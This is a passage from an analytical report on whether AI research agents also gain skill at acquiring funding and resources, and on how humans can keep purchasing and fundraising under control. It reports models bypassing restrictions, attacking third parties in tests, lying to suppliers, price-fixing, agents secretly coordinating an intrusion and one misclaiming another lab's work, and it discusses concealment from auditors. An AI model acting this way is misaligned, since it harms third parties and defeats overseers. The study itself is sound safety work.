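A developer who worries about persuasive agents might want one that is very good at battery chemistry but bad at asking people for things. That may be difficult to build, because learning to do research may also make an agent good at raising money and winning people over, even if the developer never trained it to do either. An agent that has learned to make honest requests may also know most of what it needs to make dishonest ones.

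### A red car and a blue car

In a September 2021 chat moderated by Soares, Richard Ngo and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how closely such abilities go together. They were discussing AI systems that could take over the world, which is a very different task from winning a grant. But much of their disagreement was about how an ability learned on one task carries over to others, which also matters for grants.

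Yudkowsky's comparison was with a system that drives red cars. It will also drive a blue car well, even if nobody trains it on one, because steering and braking don't depend on the paint. Its makers might manage to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but they should not expect it to be unable to drive them.

Developers train models with gradient descent, which changes a model's internal numbers a little at a time in whatever direction improves its score. Yudkowsky argued that on a hard task, which contains many smaller problems, this process is more likely to find one set of general problem-solving patterns than a separate solution for each problem. Those patterns then work on other tasks as well. For example, natural selection favored human ancestors who were good at chipping flint handaxes and outwitting each other, but people today can also build nuclear power plants.

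Yudkowsky also cited an old argument with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training in many fields. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 later generalised even more than Yudkowsky had predicted, and with a simpler design.

Research may teach an agent how to pursue goals in the world, even if it seems too bookish to do so. Yudkowsky argued that mathematicians pursue goals too, since they prove small theorems on the way to large ones. Scientists also have to come up with hypotheses about the real world and find experiments that would distinguish between them. When the battery group clamps some cells more tightly than others, it chooses that action for what the result will reveal. Fundraising also involves choosing actions for their effects, such as deciding which result to show a sceptical panel first, so a good experimenter may have had more practice at it than it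 appears.

Yudkowsky agreed that someone could in principle build an AI driver for red cars that was useless with blue ones, but he thought the first to come out of training would probably drive both. His answer to whether an AI could be good only at designing molecular machines, without also being superhuman at manipulating people, was "Perhaps, but not by default". He was more hopeful about theorem-proving, where he thought a system might plausibly become superhuman without being much of an agent.

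The comparison depends on the two tasks requiring nearly the same skills. This is roughly true of ordering lithium sulfide, because choosing the right grade takes the same knowledge of chemistry as using it. Research skill also helps in persuading a technician to leave a secure job, but that task requires an ability to win people over as well.

### Ngo's reply

Ngo also started from human evolution but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Evolution shaped people to survive and to gain power within a tribe, but did very little to make them good at science. Human scientific talent may therefore be quite poor compared with what is possible, and developers can train AI for science directly. Ngo expected that an AI as good at science as Einstein would be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

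In the comments under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo described this as a matter of comparative advantage, meaning what someone is best at relative to others. Ngo argued that humans took over the world before solving the Riemann hypothesis because their intelligence, though general, is directed more at building civilisations than at mathematics. Ngo hoped that AI systems would be capable of groundbreaking science before they were capable of taking over the world. A commenter objected that people may simply not have been very interested in the Riemann hypothesis, and that a fairer test would compare a history in which all of humanity was trying to prove it with one in which everybody was trying to take over the world.

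So far AI has developed in the order Ngo hoped for. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and in the same month all fifteen businesses that Andon Labs handed to agents lost money.

But an AI can be good at something even if it is much better at other things. It could be far better at chemistry than at fundraising and still raise more money than most chemists. Ngo expected the argument to stop being useful once systems could easily take over the world, even though that isn't what they are best at. For grants, that point would come much sooner, since an applicant only has to beat the other applicants.

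Ngo also thought a researcher might lack the long-term memory, motivation and ability to stay coherent over long periods that a chief executive needs. Mathematics seemed to Ngo to be much more about recognising patterns. An agent trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might analyse the data very well but lose track of its task if left running for a month.

Yudkowsky answered with the example of Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000. Ngo didn't find a factor of ten surprising, and Yudkowsky said a factor of a hundred wouldn't surprise him either. A six-month fundraising campaign is about 180 times as long as a one-day experiment. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, and the best ones on Vending-Bench work steadily through a simulated year. This doesn't show that the ability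 developed as a by-product of something else, because developers want agents that can work for a long time and presumably train them to do it.

Yudkowsky also said that people who don't know what it takes to prove a theorem will think of abilities as more separate than they are. Ngo thought there was also a bias in the other direction, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who didn't know about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any thinking creature could both see and hear.

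### Proofs and vending machines

Models' results in late 2026 look like evidence for Ngo. The models have helped solve previously unsolved problems in mathematics, but in Vending-Bench the best one earns about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn. Salesforce's negotiation study is perhaps the closest match to Ngo's view, since its models worked out what the other side wanted but often failed to use the information.

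The comparison is unfair, though. At public prices, the computing for the Navier–Stokes proof would cost roughly 8,000 times as much as GPT-6 Astra's simulated year of shopkeeping. Thousands of agents also worked on the proof, whereas a single agent runs a vending machine with whatever tools the testers provide. Better tools can matter a great deal, as Anthropic found when it let Claudius see what it had paid for its stock.

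Mathematics is also easier to train for. A program can check a formal proof, so a company can have a model try millions of proofs and reward the ones that work. A grant panel takes months to decide and may say little about why. Some of the gap between models' skill at proving theorems and their skill at running shops may therefore come from how quickly each kind of work produces a usable score, rather than from how the abilities are related. This would support Ngo's view that what an AI can do depends heavily on its training data. The gap could then close if companies trained their models on good enough simulations of customers and suppliers.

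Commercial scores are rising, both on Vending-Bench and on AISI's tests of the abilities needed for self-copying. It is harder to say whether models' commercial skill is catching up with their scientific skill, because the two have no common scale. One rough comparison is with skilled humans. At the end of 2026, models were ahead of them on some famous mathematical problems and well behind them at running a shop, though the models' shopkeeping had improved from almost nothing.

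Developers also have little reason to keep agents' business skills behind their research skills. Yudkowsky said that much of his concern was about which systems come first, not what is possible in principle, and he considered profitable tasks more troublesome than theorem-proving. A company that sells agents will want them to be good with customers, even if a careful designer could leave that skill out.

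### Exams and companies

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, uses building a company as an example of what exams leave out. He wrote that existing AIs were nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If people were like those AIs, he argued, each could do a few narrow parts of running a company, but other intelligent beings, perhaps angels, would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and keep the project on course.

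Another commenter called this an insane standard for human-level AI, since hardly any humans could meet it. Byrnes answered that it was only an example of something AI obviously could not do yet. He meant it for people who look at *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, and wonder what AI would still be unable to do once it can answer them.

The best score on that exam was 8% when Phan and colleagues described it in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools. Yet the same model came twelfth on Vending-Bench. Exam questions are set in advance and need only an answer, whereas somebody running a company has to keep deciding which questions to work on. Byrnes was right that a model can do very well on an exam and poorly at running a company.

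The company test is less useful for finding out which ability an agent lacks, because the agent could fail for many reasons. A founder needs money, staff, suppliers, customers, some luck and the legal right to sign documents. The bar is also much higher than research requires. An agent that built a company with $5 million in yearly revenue would fall short of it by a factor of 200, but would be better at acquiring resources than most research groups need to be.

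Fable may have been cautious because it correctly suspected that the firms it was dealing with were fake, which could explain why it placed twelfth. A low score shows that a model didn't do the task, but it doesn't show whether the model could have, especially if the model had reasons to hold back.

### What a correlation would show

A single model is weak evidence, so a researcher might compare science and business scores across fifty models released between 2023 and 2026. The two scores would almost certainly rise together, but this would be little evidence that one skill comes with the other, because newer models tend to be better at both. Similarly, schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older and have had more lessons.

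Science and business scores can be strongly correlated across models even if special talents for the two are unrelated. Suppose a model's science score is *S = G + s* and its business score is *B = G + b*, where *G* is general capability, and *s* and *b* are special talents that vary equally between models and are unrelated to each other or to *G*. If *G* accounts for 90% of the variance in each score, the correlation between *S* and *B* is 0.9. If the standard deviation of *G* is only a sixth as large among models released in the same month, while *s* and *b* vary as much as before, the correlation among those models is 0.2.

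Comparing models of about the same date and cost would therefore be more informative. If the models that were better at science were also reliably better at raising money and haggling, that would support Yudkowsky, while almost no relation between the two sets of scores would support Ngo.

Even then, the result would depend on what *G* is, which can't be determined from scores alone. *G* might be a general ability to reason, which helps with both chemistry and customers. That is the ability Yudkowsky was talking about, so a comparison that holds it constant discards most of the evidence for his view. Or *G* might mostly reflect when a model was trained. Companies train each new model on more mathematics, more code and more office work, so these abilities would improve together even if they had nothing in common.

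An experiment could better show whether research training also improves a model's ability to get resources. A developer could take two copies of one model and give the first extra training in mathematics and laboratory science. The second would get the same amount of training in something unrelated, such as translation. Both copies would then write grant proposals and negotiate with suppliers. If the first did clearly better, its research training would have given it some skill at getting resources.

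A sceptic could still say that the training only brought out skills the models already had. Language models learn from human writing, including sales emails, fundraising letters and advice on asking for a pay rise, so experiments on them can't show what research would teach an agent that had never read about money.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, comes closer to having research skill without the skill to get resources. It is extremely good at one scientific task and can't write a letter. Nobody in the debate thinks such tools are good at fundraising, and Yudkowsky readily agreed that AI could outperform people at quite a few tasks without being general enough even to try taking over the world. But AlphaFold doesn't choose a research question or decide what to do when an experiment fails. An agent running the battery project has to do both, and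 any agent that can do both has already learned a fair amount about planning.

Researchers also have to persuade people. Ngo guessed that science would worry Yudkowsky more than theorem-proving because humans have to understand and judge the results, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was one reason. To convince other chemists that cracks caused the damage, the battery group has to anticipate and answer their doubts. Answering a grant panel's objections is much the same work, so research probably teaches an agent some of the persuasion that premise 3 treats as a separate skill. It gives less practice at judging whether a stranger will keep a promise, or at getting something in return for a concession.

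### From honest requests to dishonest ones

The comparison to two cars fits honest and dishonest requests better than it fits chemistry and fundraising. When Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a supplier about what it was paying for soda, an honest message could have been the same except for the price.

Suppose the battery group lets its agent ask for 500 hours on the university's computers, and the agent gets them. It then tries to get another 500 hours for something nobody has approved.

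| Part of the work | The approved 500 hours | The unapproved 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Work out which machines to ask for, and when | The same |
| Modelling other people | Work out what the computer manager cares about | The same, and also when the manager looks at the records |
| Persuasion | Explain the real purpose | Invent a purpose, just as clearly |
| Legal standing | The university agrees to the terms | Nobody has agreed to anything |
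| Reputation | The group's record helps | It helps until somebody finds out |
| Concealment | None | Needed for as long as the records exist |

The agent can reuse nearly everything in the table's first three rows. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether training could prevent this by making a system spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He also doubted that an AI's workings divide neatly into a good part and a bad part. A sentence that reassures the computer manager is the same kind of output whether or not it is true.

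Legal standing and reputation carry over much less well, because they belong to the university. If the agent copied itself to a rented machine elsewhere, it would lose both and face the identity checks that stopped the models in AISI's tests. If it stayed and misused its existing account, it would keep both. An agent can therefore acquire resources without approval most easily when it already has a job it was approved to do.

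Approved work gives an agent little practice at concealment, and keeping up a lie through a year of invoices is harder than lying in one email. But some research skill probably transfers to concealment too, because an agent that can predict a reviewer's questions about an experiment will find it easier to predict an auditor's questions about a bill.

None of this requires the agent to have improper goals. Yudkowsky imagined a planner that only solves hypothetical problems and has no goals in the real world. If someone describes the real world to it as a hypothetical, the same planner will produce a plan that works in reality. Similarly, a fraudster who got hold of an honest fundraising agent could use what it knows about donors, though the agent's refusals might slow the fraudster down.

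### Access that nobody gave

Incidents in 2026 showed that models sometimes gain access without permission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, with minimal real-world impact. Anthropic and AISI (2026) both investigated more serious cases, in which models took unauthorised action against real third parties during cybersecurity tests.

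These are partly cases of carry-over, because the abilities that models used in the approved tests also worked on people and systems outside the tests. Those abilities were mostly technical, however, so the incidents are weaker evidence of whether someone good at writing grant proposals would also be good at fraud.

The incidents are also evidence about motive, because a model with the skill but no inclination to use it would have stopped at the restriction. The inclination seems to have come from the task. In the four incidents it assessed, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned exercise, and no attempt to hide what they did. It blamed recklessness, meaning that the models kept trying to finish even when this could do harm, and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. An agent like that can take resources without wanting them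 for their own sake if it runs short of what its task requires, as happens in most research projects.

Knowing that an action is wrong also does little to stop a model from taking it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing after calling the practice unethical. AISI's definition of alignment includes respect for the limits people set, so a model that can state a limit but ignores it is still misaligned under that definition.

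A model's inclination to act can change without much change in its skill. When Anthropic recreated its most worrying incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models were presumably still able to take such actions. They did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure means for real systems.

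Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. The milder cases are closer to what happens in a laboratory. An agent researching batteries could easily find that useful data costs more than its budget allows, and it should then ask for the money or do without.

Premise 4, that the skill also works for purposes nobody approved, therefore holds for an agent's own abilities, such as planning and persuasion. It is weaker for resources that the agent can get only through someone else's approval or reputation. How much harm follows depends on the agent's motives, and the incidents are a reason not to assume good motives, even in models that answer ethical questions correctly.

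### Removing the skill

A developer could try to keep the research ability without the ability to get resources, most simply by leaving acquisition out of the training. Ngo suggested something similar for long-term planning, arguing that agents may never develop a long attention span if they are trained in settings where it brings no advantage. Yudkowsky thought limiting attention span was a sensible precaution, to be relaxed slowly and only as far as the problem requires, but that it wouldn't make the system safe. He worried, among other things, that information about the past could leak through whatever the system could still see. The limit would also hamper a battery project, since an agent that forgets everything after a day can't follow a cell through a thousand charges.

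Yudkowsky allowed that a specialised system might work. He imagined an AI that designs molecular machines much as a beaver builds dams, with several specialised ways of learning but no general one, so it never learns enough about the wider world to understand people. He considered this one of the more plausible miracles, but did not expect it to happen.

Another approach is to filter the unwanted subject out of a model's training data. AISI tested this on protein models that anyone can download and found that it weakened the targeted abilities while largely sparing others. But the effect did not necessarily last if someone fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. That matters less for a model that stays on its developer's computers, because outsiders can't retrain it freely.

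Filtering persuasion would be much harder than filtering biology. A developer can leave particular proteins out of a database, but persuasion appears throughout ordinary writing, including scientific writing. The introduction to a chemistry paper explains why the reader should care, and the discussion section deals with objections. A model that had never seen persuasion would probably write bad papers, and might also be poor at noticing exaggerated claims in other people's papers.

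Developers can also train a model to refuse, which leaves the skill in place but changes what the model is willing to do with it. This can work to some extent, as when Fable refused to give websites a false date of birth. It is also more precise than keeping the model ignorant, because a model can learn to write an honest proposal and turn down a dishonest one, while a model that doesn't know how to persuade anybody can't write either. But the model has to keep refusing when it is short of something it needs and close to finishing, which is when the models in the incidents did worst.

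A filter could most easily remove practical knowledge, such as how to open a cloud account, which suppliers sell to universities, and what a purchase order looks like. Losing it would hurt research very little. But companies publish most of this information for customers, and an agent with a web browser could relearn it in a few minutes.

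## Leaving funding, purchasing and hiring to humans

Developers may not be able to remove a research agent's ability to get resources, but people can choose not to use it. Premise 2, that an agent running a project end to end must obtain its resources itself, is true by definition, so the practical question is how much people would lose by keeping that part of the work. A battery group could raise its own money and hire its own technician, and let an agent choose the compositions, design the tests and interpret the results.

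### Four ways to share an acquisition

People can step in at different points of an acquisition. The table compares four arrangements.

| Step | Humans do everything after the specification | Humans sign what the agent has negotiated | The agent buys within a limit | A separate AI service does the buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the need | Agent | Agent | Agent | Research agent |
| Find a source | Human | Agent | Agent | Service |
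| Persuade or negotiate | Human | Agent | Agent | Service |
| Commit | Human | Human | Agent, up to the limit | Service, within a budget |
| Receive and check | Human, using the agent's tests | Human and agent | Human and agent | Human and research agent |
| Skill the research agent still needs | Knowing what the work requires and why | Almost all of it | All of it, for small purchases | Knowing what the work requires and why |

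When humans do everything after the specification, the agent needs only chemistry to obtain a salt. It specifies 50 grams of lithium sulfide packed under argon, and the laboratory manager handles the purchase. Getting X-ray time at a synchrotron requires more from the agent, because whoever writes to the review panel has to explain why the cells need an X-ray every 100 charges, and the agent may be the only one who knows. It would have to supply the hypothesis, the plan and an answer for the sceptical reviewer, which make up most of a good proposal. The human would choose the opening and deal with the panel.

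The agent would also have to say what it could do without, because if it asks for ten things and the budget covers six, somebody has to know which six matter most. It also still has to convince one person, the human who acts on its list, and marking all ten items "essential" is already a mild attempt to do that.

When humans sign contracts that an agent has negotiated, they control spending, but they see each contract only after the agent has finished persuading the supplier. Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's shop, worked roughly this way in its second phase, when it checked with a person before every purchase. If an agent lied about a competitor's price, the contract may look like a good deal, so the person signing would have to read the correspondence as well.

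A spending limit works best for compute and catalogue goods, where there is little to negotiate. It needs to cover the total as well as each order, since fifty orders of $500 come to $25,000. It is much less useful for X-ray time or hiring, because it doesn't restrict what an agent may promise a panel or a technician.

If a separate AI service handled purchasing, the research agent would have about as much left to do as it would with a human buyer. The service might also be easier to supervise than one agent that does everything, because it needs to know about suppliers and delivery times but not about the group's unpublished ideas. This arrangement answers the claim that a useful research agent must be able to get resources itself, but the project would still rely on an AI that can, and somebody would have to trust that AI.

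These arrangements remove different parts of agency, which requires a goal, some knowledge of the situation, the ability to plan, and the means to act. A human has all four, but people often divide them up. A management consultant plans for a client who has the goal and the money, and an executor carries out the wishes of someone who has died. Money makes many kinds of action possible, so an agent without a payment card loses much of its ability to act. An agent that only writes specifications may also know little about its situation, such as which suppliers are short of stock or who sits on the panel.

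Planning is the hardest part of acquiring resources to take away from an agent, because research also requires planning. But an agent can plan for a goal without sharing it. Auditors work out how they would steal from a company to find the gaps in its accounts, and most have no wish to steal. People could therefore use an agent's plans for getting resources without giving it a reason to want those resources or the means to get them.

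### Who can sign

The fourth step, commitment, legally requires a person or an organisation. A contract needs parties that a court can hold to it, such as a scientist, a university or a company. An AI system cannot own the furnace, owe money for a rented machine, or be the employer who is liable when a technician gets hurt. A bank also has to know which person or organisation is behind an account.

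Even so, a human doesn't have to carry out each transaction. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two computer programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. The contract binds the people or organisations using the programs. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

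A university should therefore expect to be bound by terms its agent accepts. It may be bound even if the agent exceeded an internal limit, since the supplier had no way of knowing about the limit. For ordinary purchases, then, whether to require a human signature is mostly the university's own choice.

The law and funders' rules leave less choice elsewhere. American federal research grants normally go to an institution, and an official authorised to act for it submits the application. Ethics committees expect a named person to be responsible for a study, and some dangerous materials require a licence holder. The battery group's safety officer shows why such rules exist. The officer's signature is useful because the officer has looked at the glovebox and will have to answer for a mistake.

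However, an organisation can delegate a great deal. If a company's directors gave an agent control of a budget of several million dollars, the company would generally be legally responsible for the contracts the agent made, even if nobody there had read them.

### Drexler's separate roles

Drexler discusses medical research in his 2019 report, partly in reply to Soares's example of a system that cures cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. He lists the people involved, including scientists who develop techniques, managers who allocate resources, physicians, patients, regulators and citizens' groups. Developing even one diagnostic test draws on several areas of expertise. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of this as a single task for one system to learn, and expects them to automate it piece by piece.

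Drexler thinks that investing resources, experimenting on living subjects and treating patients all call for strong human oversight. Laws and institutional rules typically require it already. He therefore regards oversight as "part of the task" rather than an obstacle to it. On this view, an agent that cured cancer without getting its spending approved would have left out part of the job. AI could help by describing how each research plan would affect people and predicting which parts the overseers would object to, so that they could spend their limited time on those parts.

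This is convincing about patients, who have a right to refuse, but less so about money, because people can oversee fundraising without doing it themselves. A committee could approve an agent's budget and list of funders, then let the agent write to those funders. Drexler gives good reasons for humans to decide where the money goes, but they don't show that humans must also raise it.

He also argues that competition gives people little reason to hand over their most important decisions. Machines have an advantage in missile guidance and financial trading, where speed is critical. Strategic decisions are less urgent, and a system that could make an excellent one could instead suggest several excellent options, from which someone in a hurry could quickly pick. The battery group might choose between a new furnace and more X-ray time once or twice a year, so waiting a day for a human to decide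 would delay its work very little, and less than waiting a day for every jar of powder.

An agent that writes the list of options can still influence the choice. Drexler addresses this through what developers train the agent to do. Suppose an agent recommends a furnace that would be worth *V* to the group, and the group buys it with probability *a*. If training rewards the agent for what actually happens, its expected score is *aV*. By exaggerating, it might raise *a* from 40% to 80% and double its score, although the furnace is no better. If training instead scores the expected result *given that the group buys the furnace*, the score is *V* whether or not the agent exaggerates.

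Drexler admits that competition could still reward AI systems whose advice is appealing but bad. His method suits an adviser to somebody who already has the money, but it doesn't suit a fundraiser, whose job is to raise *a*. This gives the battery group a separate reason to keep its research agent out of fundraising, since training it to win over panels might also make its advice to the group less honest.

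In a later essay, Drexler proposes a general arrangement he calls an open agency. Some AI models propose plans, others criticise them, and humans choose with the critics' help. Most proposals are discarded. Separate agents then carry out the chosen steps, each with a budget, a schedule and some way of holding it to account. Drexler thinks a single agent is fine for tasks one person would do alone, such as driving a car or playing a board game. But building a factory or developing a drug takes many skills over a long time, and he sees little to gain from merging the planning, the work and the auditing into one opaque process.

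In the battery group, one model might propose ten experiments and another look for flaws in them. The group would pick two, and a purchasing agent would get $2,000 and three weeks to obtain the salts. These limits also give the agent less reason to seek more money, since an agent that only has to deliver two jars of powder by the end of the month has little use for a million dollars, while one with an open-ended goal could always find a use for it.

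Drexler cautions that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The same very capable model could fill every role, so the purchasing agent might know how to design an electrolyte, and the research agent might be able to persuade a supplier. An open agency therefore restricts what each agent is permitted to do without removing its skills. People who use one can reject premise 2 and still accept that getting resources takes skill and that the skill carries over to other purposes.

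### How human scientists divide the work

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, clearly separated scientific work from funding and purchasing. Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took charge in September 1942. Within days he had obtained the highest priority rating for scarce materials, and his deputy had bought some 1,200 tons of uranium ore stored in a warehouse on Staten Island. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs, and he did not have to raise the roughly $2 billion that the project cost.

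Groves still depended on the physicists to tell him what to get. When he asked scientists in Chicago how much bomb material they would need, they said their estimate was probably right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to plan for between ten and a thousand guests. A human who buys for a research agent could easily be in the same position, and would need the agent to be frank about how unsure it was.

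Oppenheimer did much of the recruiting himself. He travelled to ask physicists to move to a remote plateau in New Mexico for work he could not always describe. When some of those he most wanted objected to the scientists being put in uniform, he had to find an arrangement they would accept. Other physicists probably trusted him more than they would have trusted an army recruiter. He could easily leave money and ore to Groves, but hiring was harder to separate from the science.

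Some institutes spare their scientists from fundraising. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute pays for the research at its Janelia campus in Virginia, so group leaders there don't have to depend on outside grants. In Britain, the Medical Research Council has long funded its Laboratory of Molecular Biology for several years at a time. The scientists still have to persuade people to hire them and to approve their work in reviews, but they do this every few years, before people who know their work, and can spend much of the time in between on research.

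These institutes are unusual, but ordinary research teams also divide the work. Many journals ask authors to state who did what, using a list of 14 roles called the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), one of which is "funding acquisition". González-Salmón, Di Césare and colleagues, in *Beyond authorship*, examined these statements in 714,732 articles. Only 10.8% of first authors, who are usually junior and do much of the hands-on work, had helped to acquire the funding, compared with 32.6% of last authors, who are usually senior. The same person rarely both acquired funding and curated data. That pair of roles scored 0.07 on the study's measure of overlap, while developing the idea and designing the method scored 0.40.

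Assraf and Fire (2025), in *Behind the Byline*, found a similar pattern in about 403,000 articles. Software and analysis fell mostly to authors listed near the start, and funding and supervision to those near the end. *Co-contributorship Network and Division of Labor in Individual Scientific Collaborations* (2019) finds that "team-players", a group it calls the backbone of scientific studies, seldom provide funding or supervision.

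So far, AI does not seem to have much changed the work of obtaining research funding and resources. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied 117,211 papers in the journal PLOS ONE. In 2018–19, an average of 30.9% of a paper's authors helped obtain funding and resources, while 67.7% helped carry out the research. In 2024–25, after language models had spread, the figures were 29.3% and 65.7%. Bianchini and Coroama had expected funding to be less affected than coding or writing, because it depends on laboratory facilities and institutional responsibilities. They also cite usage data from mid-2026 in which research administration made up less than 2% of scientists' requests to ChatGPT.

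So on a typical paper, most authors did useful research without raising the money for it. This is good evidence that an agent could do the same. But the statements record only whether someone had a role, not how much they did, and a student who drafted three pages of a grant application may not be listed as a fundraiser.

The people who raise the money often help with the research too. In González-Salmón and colleagues' data, 48% of last authors helped develop the idea for the study and 51% supervised it. Many were first authors earlier in their careers, so they can recognize a convincing experiment. A human who raises money for an agent's project would probably need similar knowledge, and might reasonably want a say in choosing the research question. A professional fundraiser who didn't understand the chemistry would have to rely on the agent to answer every question from the panel.

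### A laboratory that was ready to use

An AI laboratory in Yokohama shows how much agents can do when people have obtained everything beforehand. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes the laboratory, which Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues built to study defects in diamond whose spins behave like tiny magnets. Microwave pulses can turn the spins, and laser light can read them out. Humans assembled the apparatus, told the agents what it could do, and gave a safety agent preset limits, such as those on voltage and power. Other agents ran the study within those limits: some proposed questions, one acted as principal investigator, and others did the computing, ran the instrument, passed on documents and reviewed the result.

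The principal investigator rejected 75 proposals over about 30 hours, including everything in the first 17 batches, because they were already known, illogical, unimportant or impossible to test. The proposers also kept returning to the same few ideas until the manager agent told them which ones to avoid.

Each spin responds slightly differently to a pulse, and nobody knows the exact mix of responses in a given diamond. The remaining question was how many calibration settings a scientist must measure to predict the diamond's response to any sequence of up to *L* pulses, if only the phase of each pulse varies. The original proposal showed that 8*L*² + 6*L* + 1 would be enough. The principal investigator then proved that *L*² + 1 is enough and that no smaller number can guarantee a correct prediction. For sequences of up to three pulses, this reduced the number of settings from 91 to 10.

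The agents then tested the result on the diamond. The principal investigator rejected the first design because an ordinary method of filling in missing values would have made the same predictions, so success would have shown nothing new. A run with a better design agreed with the theory on all ten accuracy criteria, but its control measurements failed because the signal had drifted during recording. The signal had also jumped by 2.9% when somebody in the laboratory switched on the lights. The agents called the run inconclusive, changed the procedure without relaxing the criteria, and recorded for another six hours. This time the controls passed too. The main measured quantity was 40.0 thousandths of a photon count. The theory had predicted 39.7, and the simpler methods had predicted zero.

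The agents chose the question, proved the theorem, and found and fixed the flaw in their own experiment, all without raising money or buying anything. Keigo Arai, one of the paper's human authors, secured the funding, according to its list of contributions. The agents also had a supercomputer for checking their mathematics. This study is the best evidence here that agents can do valuable physical research with supplied resources, and human control of the funding doesn't seem to have held it back.

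Leaving purchasing to humans did affect which study the agents could do. The proposers worked from a description of the equipment, and the principal investigator rejected ideas that the equipment could not test. The apparatus works at room temperature, so if the best idea had required a cryostat, which cools a sample to very low temperatures, the agents would have had no way to get one. A human physicist might have asked a colleague for one. The laboratory could partly make up for this by having agents list the good ideas they rejected for lack of equipment, along with what each would need. The agents would then do only the first step of an acquisition, specifying what is needed, and humans would decide whether to buy or borrow it.

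The diamond is also an easy case because the agents could reuse the same piece. A battery project uses up salts and cells, so its humans would have to keep buying supplies.

### A city of agents applying for grants

The spin laboratory had only one study and one instrument, but when many agents want the same resources, somebody has to decide who gets them, even if a human holds the supply. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, where agents compete for computing grants. The paper opens with an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found a hidden way to communicate and organised themselves to break into another company's systems. Some took on the job of recruiting others. The paper uses the incident to illustrate its premise that large groups of agents will organise themselves in some way whether or not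 people plan it, so people should design the organisation.

Research City has about ten thousand AI researchers, a few hundred of which are principal investigators with their own research styles and records. A human "mayor" holds a single pool of credit, measured in dollars of compute. The mayor sends selected laboratories a call for proposals with a subject, a budget and a deadline, instead of assigning tasks. Each principal investigator there either writes a proposal or explains in writing why it would rather not.

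Three AI judges score every proposal separately. One considers whether the method would support the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether the proposal is bold enough. The best proposals win grants, and unspent credit goes back to the pool. A winning principal investigator then directs a group of about a hundred agents.

Over several calls, the laboratories submitted about 150 proposals and won a few dozen grants. No human had to act between the opening of each call and the first project reports. The judge that scored boldness gave scores about 12 points lower, out of 100, than the other two judges. Asaria and colleagues don't yet know whether that judge is too harsh or the proposals are not bold enough.

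The mayor's first subject was improving the pretraining of language models, the long first stage in which they learn from huge amounts of text. The laboratories became interested in "growing" a model, which means building it from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. An early project showed a small gain but left open whether to count the compute used to train the smaller model. Another laboratory proposed to repeat the work with that compute included, and reported that the grown model reached the same quality with about 30% less compute in total. Other laboratories in the city tested the claim and did not all agree, so the mayor has opened a new call to settle it.

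Asaria and colleagues suggest that a central planner would have had to guess in advance that the accounting was the problem. They have not yet tested whether a planner with the same compute would do worse, and no outsider has reviewed the city's papers. The results are therefore better evidence that the grant system can run than that it is a good way to do research.

The human-held pool matters for premise 2 because it moved fundraising inside the project, where the agents still had to do it. They didn't write to a foundation or pitch to an investor, because the mayor had already supplied the compute. But each principal investigator in the city had to obtain compute by writing a proposal good enough to beat its rivals.

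Some features of the city limit what persuasion can achieve. Applicants and judges never exchange messages, so an agent cannot wear a judge down or offer a favour. Laboratories lose no credit for reporting a failed experiment, so they have less reason to exaggerate their results. "Skeptic" agents can also win grants to check other laboratories' work. But a principal investigator's record can count in later rounds if the mayor lets the judges see it. Investigators who write winning proposals would then tend to win more, and over many rounds the city might favour good fundraisers as well as good researchers.

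Agents that had to win their own funding would also benefit from a false record of their work. In one funded project, an agent looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, treated another laboratory's experiment as its own earlier work and cited the figures. This may have been innocent, since the paper doesn't link it to an attempt to win a grant. But a judge who read only the written record could have credited the agent with work it had not done.

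The judges are also AI models, so persuading them is not quite the same as persuading people. An agent might learn to use a phrase that earns a few extra points from a particular judge but might do nothing for a panel of chemists. Explaining clearly why an experiment is worth its cost would help with both AI judges and human funders. Asaria and colleagues did not test how well the city's best applicants would do with human funders.

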